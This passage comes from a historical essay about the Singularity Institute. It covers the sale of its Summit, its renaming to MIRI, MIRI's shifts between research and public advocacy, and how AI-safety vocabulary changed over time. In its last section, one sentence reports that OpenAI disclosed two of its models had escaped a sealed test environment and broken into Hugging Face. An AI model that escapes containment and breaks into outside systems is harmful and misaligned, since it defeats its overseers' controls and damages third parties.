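Outsiders were also pressing the institute to concentrate on research. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. One of his complaints was that its staff seemed to spend most of their time on activities other than AI or the theory of making it friendly, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. Selling the Summit and spinning out CFAR largely addressed this complaint. But the critique cannot have prompted the change of direction, because the institute had made its plan in 2011 and SU had approached the institute before Karnofsky wrote.

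The institute cut back on publicity after the sale. Michael Anissimov, its media director, left in January 2013. In MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser attributed the departure to SU's purchase of the Summit and major changes in how MIRI communicated with the public.

### A bargain over a word

Fox published *The Singularity Wars* two weeks after the institute took its new name. The title was a joke. With a Singularity University and a Singularity Institute in the same part of California, he had expected something like the feud between the Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, but the two settled the matter amicably.

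He thought the sale made sense because the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and much closer to what SU did. The later programmes support his view, but "always" is an overstatement, since much of the 2007 programme was about the dangers of AI.

Fox summed up the deal as "Coase rules!". The economist Ronald Coase studied what happens when one party's activity harms another's. His best-known argument is that if it is clear who owns a right, and the parties can bargain easily, they will trade it until it belongs to whoever values it most, no matter who owned it at first. The original ownership does decide who pays whom.

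The two organisations fitted this fairly well, since each made the other's name less useful by using the same word. SU was building a business around "singularity", while the institute's director had come to think the word was driving people away. If, for illustration, the name was worth $300,000 to SU and $50,000 to the institute, any price between those figures would leave both better off, and SU would end up with the word. If the institute had valued the name more than SU did, SU could not have made it an acceptable offer.

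The deal took about a year from SU's approach. Muehlhauser weakened his bargaining position in June by writing on a public website that the institute might be better off without its name. A buyer who read that would have had reason to offer less, but nobody involved has said whether SU did. SU bought only the "Singularity Institute" brand, not the entire "Singularity" brand as Fox wrote, and anyone else could go on using the word "Singularity".

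Fox's low opinion of SU is weaker evidence than his account of the institute. He accepted Muehlhauser's point that SU would dispute his opinion, and added that he had formed it "under the influence of certain SI [Singularity Institute] people". He had also reported in the essay that Yudkowsky called what SU did "technoyay". In the end, Fox saw no sense in arguing about words. He wrote that "singularity" now covered accelerating change in general, so it was correct to say that SU was doing singularity work.

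### How the institute chose "MIRI"

The institute announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013 and said it had chosen the name after "much discussion and market research". Muehlhauser expected supporters to complain that the name did not describe what the organisation did, but he wrote that, according to the market research, this was "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be very general.

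He never published the research. The announcement does not say how many people the institute asked, how it found them or which names it showed them. The March newsletter repeats the same summary almost word for word. The institute may have surveyed hundreds of strangers or talked to a few friends. Still, it wanted to hire researchers, so it was sensible to ask them where they would feel comfortable working.

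Muehlhauser cited five institutions as models: Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems, the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study, and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The comparison flattered MIRI, which was small and little known outside its own circle. The Santa Fe Institute's name can reveal only its location because scientists already know what the institute is. The warning about changing scope was more convincing, since the institute had itself gone from trying to build AI to warning about it. Readers joked that it had been for AI before it was against it, because its original full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, no longer fit.

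One reader answering Muehlhauser's June post had recommended a name like "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", though nobody had proposed that exact name. The reader argued that words such as "safety" and "friendliness" would make newcomers think of Hollywood, so the name should suggest advanced technical research and perhaps a university connection. The reader's model was also the Institute for Advanced Study, and the reader suggested "Center for Advanced AI Research". Someone replied that this might scare people who were worried about AI.

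Fox liked "machine intelligence" because it avoided "artificial intelligence", which he saw as a second embarrassing term. That phrase had fallen out of favour in the early 1990s, during one of the field's slumps, and he said the software industry had shunned it ever since. He had worked at a start-up called Unicorn where nobody used it even inside the company, although one of the founders had a master's degree in AI. In his view, the institute had dropped "two taboo words at once". That may have been true in the software business, but the term was more acceptable in universities, and two of Muehlhauser's five models had AI in their names.

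Fox also made the best case against the new name. He thought it was accurate but perhaps too broad, since it could describe any AI research group. MIRI wanted to make a good intelligence explosion more likely and a bad one less likely, and it did not want to rush towards machine intelligence, but the new name would also have suited a laboratory that did. Muehlhauser's answer about generality does not fully address this objection, because including "safety" would have made the organisation's aim clear without tying it to a particular line of research.

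But the researchers may have used "partisan" to mean being on a side. "The Center for AI Safety" was the most popular of Muehlhauser's four suggestions among the readers who replied in June, though some disliked it. One said "safety" reminded them of parents telling children to fasten their seatbelts. Another asked who would want to join people worrying about the safety of something that did not yet exist. The institute did not choose the name, and another organisation later adopted it.

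## What became of the Summit, the institute and the names used for AI safety

SU never held another Singularity Summit of the old kind. Its first Summit after the purchase, called Singularity University Summit Europe, took place on 15 and 16 November 2013 at the Liszt Academy of Music in Budapest. Brad Templeton, who had spoken about self-driving cars at the 2009 Summit and by then taught at SU, described the event in *Robocars European Tour* (2013) as a combination of the "popular Singularity Summit series" and SU's own programme. He expected most of SU's faculty to attend.

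SU wanted a different audience from the institute's. *Singularity University Summit Europe 2013* (The Kurzweil Library, 2013) invited chief executives, technology chiefs and corporate strategists to an event on "exponential technologies". Afterwards the Liszt Academy (2013) reported that it had hosted SU's "first Summit", a count that excluded the seven Summits SU had bought.

SU later restarted the numbering of its summits. Singularity University (2017) called the August 2017 Global Summit in San Francisco its second annual flagship event, so the first must have been in 2016. SU expected 1,500 participants, nearly twice the attendance of the institute's larger Summits, and the subjects ranged from AI and robotics to blockchain and healthcare.

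There were also national Summits. The first Canadian one covered health, transport and the balance between privacy and freedom, according to the University of Toronto's *SingularityU summit another example of Toronto's emerging innovation hub status*. Singularity University's *SU Greece Summit* (2019) reports 1,327 attendees from more than 440 companies and 30 universities, and about 1,700 more people watching a live stream. SU now lets approved partners put on Summits in their own country or city. In numbers, it delivered the "expanded Summit" it had promised in 2012. But under the institute, the Summit had been a single conference where Kurzweil might have to debate a sceptic, as he did in 2008. SU turned it into a way of selling its courses.

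The promised co-production apparently never happened. MIRI's website still describes the Summit as an annual conference "co-produced by MIRI and Singularity University", but its list of programmes stops at 2012. The detailed chronology in Timelines lists MIRI research workshops in 2013 but no Summit.

### EA Global as a successor

The same chronology suggests that some of the Summit's characteristics passed to EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The suggestion rests on 2017 posts by Alyssa Vance and others, and on the career of Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the last three Summits and later organised EA Global in some years. Labenz is now head of events at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conference.

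The two movements were already close when the institute sold the Summit. In February 2013 a commenter under Fox's essay wrote that MIRI's closest kin outside the study of existential risk was "the efficient charity world", and another commenter added Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation. That year Leverage Research organised the first EA Summit, a seven-day forerunner of EA Global. According to the *History of effective altruism*, staff from MIRI and CFAR attended, and the keynote speakers included Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had both spoken at Singularity Summits. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute the year before, also gave a keynote.

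The people involved overlapped, but EA Global did not descend from the Summit. Leverage started the series, and most effective altruists in those years had other priorities. Global poverty was the most popular cause in the movement's first survey, in 2014, in which 813 people counted themselves as members. EA Global gave MIRI's supporters a place to meet and recruit, but it did not do the Summit's other job of presenting the idea of smarter-than-human AI to investors, reporters and scientists who had no prior interest in it.

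### What SU did with the name

The institute gave up singularity.org in stages. It opened its new site, intelligence.org, in February 2013, and by March its e-mail addresses at the old domain had stopped working. From March until at least 4 July, singularity.org redirected visitors to MIRI. By 4 August SU was running the site, and Timelines cites a page there titled "Singularity Summit", so SU may still have planned to use that name.

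The archived pages also show that the institute had controlled the domain since at least July 2011, before SU approached it. Therefore only the institute's decision to move its whole website there in the summer of 2012, and not its purchase of the domain, is evidence of whether it expected to sell.

SU does not appear to have used the "Singularity Institute" name. Its website is at su.org, and it is unclear whether it still has any use for singularity.org. Buying the name kept others from using it, which may have been SU's only aim.

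SU became a for-profit company. In 2019 it cut jobs, and its chief executive, Rob Nail, left. It now calls itself Singularity and was still publishing articles and webinars in the spring of 2026. In *Singularity*, its profile on the professional credentials site Credly, the company claims to have inspired more than 200,000 leaders in over 100 countries. Fox had noticed in 2013 that SU graduates already dropped "University" from the name and talked about having been "at Singularity last week".

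### MIRI's turn to mathematics

Besides Willey and Michael Anissimov, MIRI lost its executive assistant, Ioven Fables, who left in April 2013 because an organisation built around research needed different support. Donors seem to have taken the sale calmly. The appeal that opened on the day of the announcement reached its $115,000 target, raising $230,000 with matching funds.

In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. The November 2012 workshop was the model for this work. A formal system that must call every sentence true or false cannot consistently classify "this sentence is false", and for related reasons it cannot define truth for its own statements. MIRI reported that the workshop's four participants had avoided many of these paradoxes by giving sentences probabilities instead. The institute cared about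 this because an AI that rewrites itself has to reason about its own reasoning to judge whether its next version will reason well.

MIRI held five more of these workshops in 2013. The last, in December, was the first that Nate Soares, then working at Google, attended. MIRI hired him within three months, and he replaced Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. Muehlhauser had hoped the new strategy would bring in technical people from leading companies, and the workshops did this at least once.

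The funder that mattered most was unenthusiastic about MIRI's research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's best recent work. It concluded that the papers amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It considered giving $1.5 million a year but gave a single grant of $500,000. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is how AI has since advanced.

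MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Some evidence supported this. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic, though he had also worked with MIRI. One of the five results, on assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, later received a very positive review from a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy cited that review when it granted MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and it granted another $7.7 million in 2020. If SU paid about $1 million for the Summit and the name, the 2020 grant alone was more than seven times that.

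### Back to the public

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported slow progress on the research it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. In July 2022 it paused its newsletter. In February 2023 Yudkowsky explained in a podcast interview why he expected AI to end in catastrophe, and the interview drew far more attention than MIRI's papers had. In March he wrote an article in Time calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

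MIRI made this its policy. In May 2024 it published a communications strategy that aimed to persuade the major powers to stop developing frontier AI, and it planned a website, an online reference and a book for general readers. The next month, the team doing its most theoretical research left to work independently. MIRI had now reversed both parts of its 2013 strategy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments must prevent anyone from building one.

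The institute arguably should have kept its conference. A yearly Summit would have given I. J. Good's idea an audience through the decade in which AI became a major industry, and MIRI would not have had to find a public again in 2023. The Summit also had more influence than its later programmes suggest. The physicist Max Tegmark spoke there in 2011 on "The future of life", and in 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Carl Shulman, a researcher close to MIRI, wrote in 2015 that the Summit had "a key causal role" in getting Tegmark interested. Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the last two Summits.

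The Summit would have been a poor platform for what MIRI wanted to say in 2024. A conference that sold $635 tickets to technology enthusiasts was not an obvious place to demand that governments shut down the technology, and Yudkowsky reached a much larger audience with one podcast and one magazine article. The Summit's influence on individuals also had mixed results for AI safety, since it had helped DeepMind find its first big investor. MIRI's return to advocacy is better evidence against the research plan than against the sale. Muehlhauser had told donors that movement-building was accomplished "well enough" to move on, which was true for hiring mathematicians but far from true for changing what governments did.

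### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI's vocabulary changed only slowly after it dropped "singularity" from its name. In February 2013 it published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. In April its researchers contributed to an academic volume called *Singularity Hypotheses*, and in March 2014 it was still announcing new "Friendly AI researchers". But its tax return for 2013 had a new mission statement, which used the phrase "smarter-than-human intelligence" and neither "singularity" nor "Friendly".

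The new terms spread between 2014 and 2016, as more people and organisations entered the field. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave general readers a word for the kind of AI it warned about. Near the start of the book, Bostrom set "singularity" aside because people used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint in 2012, but Bostrom was an adviser to MIRI, so his view was not independent. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought academics and MIRI staff together in Puerto Rico for what it called an "AI safety" conference. Open Philanthropy preferred "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

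"Alignment", meaning the work of getting an AI's goals to match what people want, replaced "Friendly AI" at MIRI in 2016. Yudkowsky gave a talk on "AI alignment" that May, and in July MIRI put the word in the title of a research agenda. In 2018 the team behind LessWrong opened the AI Alignment Forum, which replaced a MIRI discussion site called the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. "Alignment" sounded more like an engineering problem than "Friendly AI", which suggested a machine with a pleasant manner. Researchers could also work on alignment without holding any view about Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

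Two of the names that Muehlhauser suggested in 2012 were later used by other organizations, one in slightly altered form. Christiano and Katja Grace launched AI Impacts, a website for research on the long-term future of AI, in 2014. Both moved in MIRI's circle and may have seen "A.I. Impacts Research" on his list, but the name also simply describes the project. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, when "AI safety" was already the ordinary name of the field, so they would not have needed Muehlhauser's blog post to think of the name.

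Like "singularity" before it, "AI safety" has since taken on more than one meaning. In 2024 Yudkowsky complained to the news site Semafor that the term now covered both "having AIs not kill everyone" and making sure that banks' AI systems give fair loans, and he wanted separate names for the two. An angry commenter on the 2012 post had raised a similar problem, asking what a "Center for AI Safety" would do about self-driving cars.

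### Did the new name help?

MIRI became better known to academics after 2013. Its new name appears in 29 works from 2013, 93 from 2016 and 138 from 2020, according to a yearly Google Scholar count quoted in Timelines. This is weak evidence that the name helped, since nobody could cite the organisation by a name it did not yet have. A fair test would need the equivalent figures for "Singularity Institute" before 2013, and an estimate of how many citations MIRI would have received under the old name once Bostrom's book came out.

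The institute had also gained some academic recognition under its old name. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the 2007 Summit, so the conference may have helped the chances of that citation more than the name hurt them.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment is even stronger evidence against the idea that the new name won MIRI acceptance. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with setting out the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid it any attention. But it also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it "for fear of being associated with MIRI". Daniel Dewey, one of the three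 people behind these judgements, knew the organisation as a former MIRI research associate. If they were right, some researchers were still avoiding the organisation after it changed its name.

The new name probably helped in small ways. Soares might have found it harder to leave Google for a "Singularity Institute", and some academics may have read a MIRI paper that they would otherwise have thrown away. Other causes seem to have mattered much more for the field as a whole. Bostrom had an Oxford post and a widely read book. Soares called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point at which leading academics began to take the risk seriously. Open Philanthropy had money for people who wanted nothing to do with MIRI. Above all, AI kept improving, which made the worry easier to explain under any name.

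### "Singularity" comes back

The heads of AI companies have since taken up the word "singularity", which Muehlhauser wanted to escape. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He added that the change was so far "much less weird" than it seemed it should be. In Yudkowsky's terms, the first statement combined Vinge's event horizon with the intelligence explosion. Kahn (2025) also combined them in *Past the event horizon?*, explaining the horizon to Fortune's readers as the point where AI begins to improve itself.

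In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Jack Clark of Anthropic had already published a short story about "a positive singularity" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, had used the same phrase at the 2007 Summit, in a talk that put it nine years away.

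Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disputed Altman's claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They pointed out that a model cannot change itself while it runs, and that people still start the process behind every improvement. But they accepted that models now write code and generate training data that go into better systems. The feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky described requires AI to speed up the making of better AI, not a model to edit itself unaided, so their objection applies to a narrower idea than the one the Singularity Institute held.

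Altman could say "singularity" without losing his audience because they already used his company's products. The institute had no such products in 2012 and had to rely on its name and a short summary. The old confusion between Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas of the singularity also persists. Fortune's article on Altman's remark explained the word through Kurzweil's 2005 book, then credited Kurzweil, who was known for his predictions, with Vinge's idea that progress would become impossible to predict.
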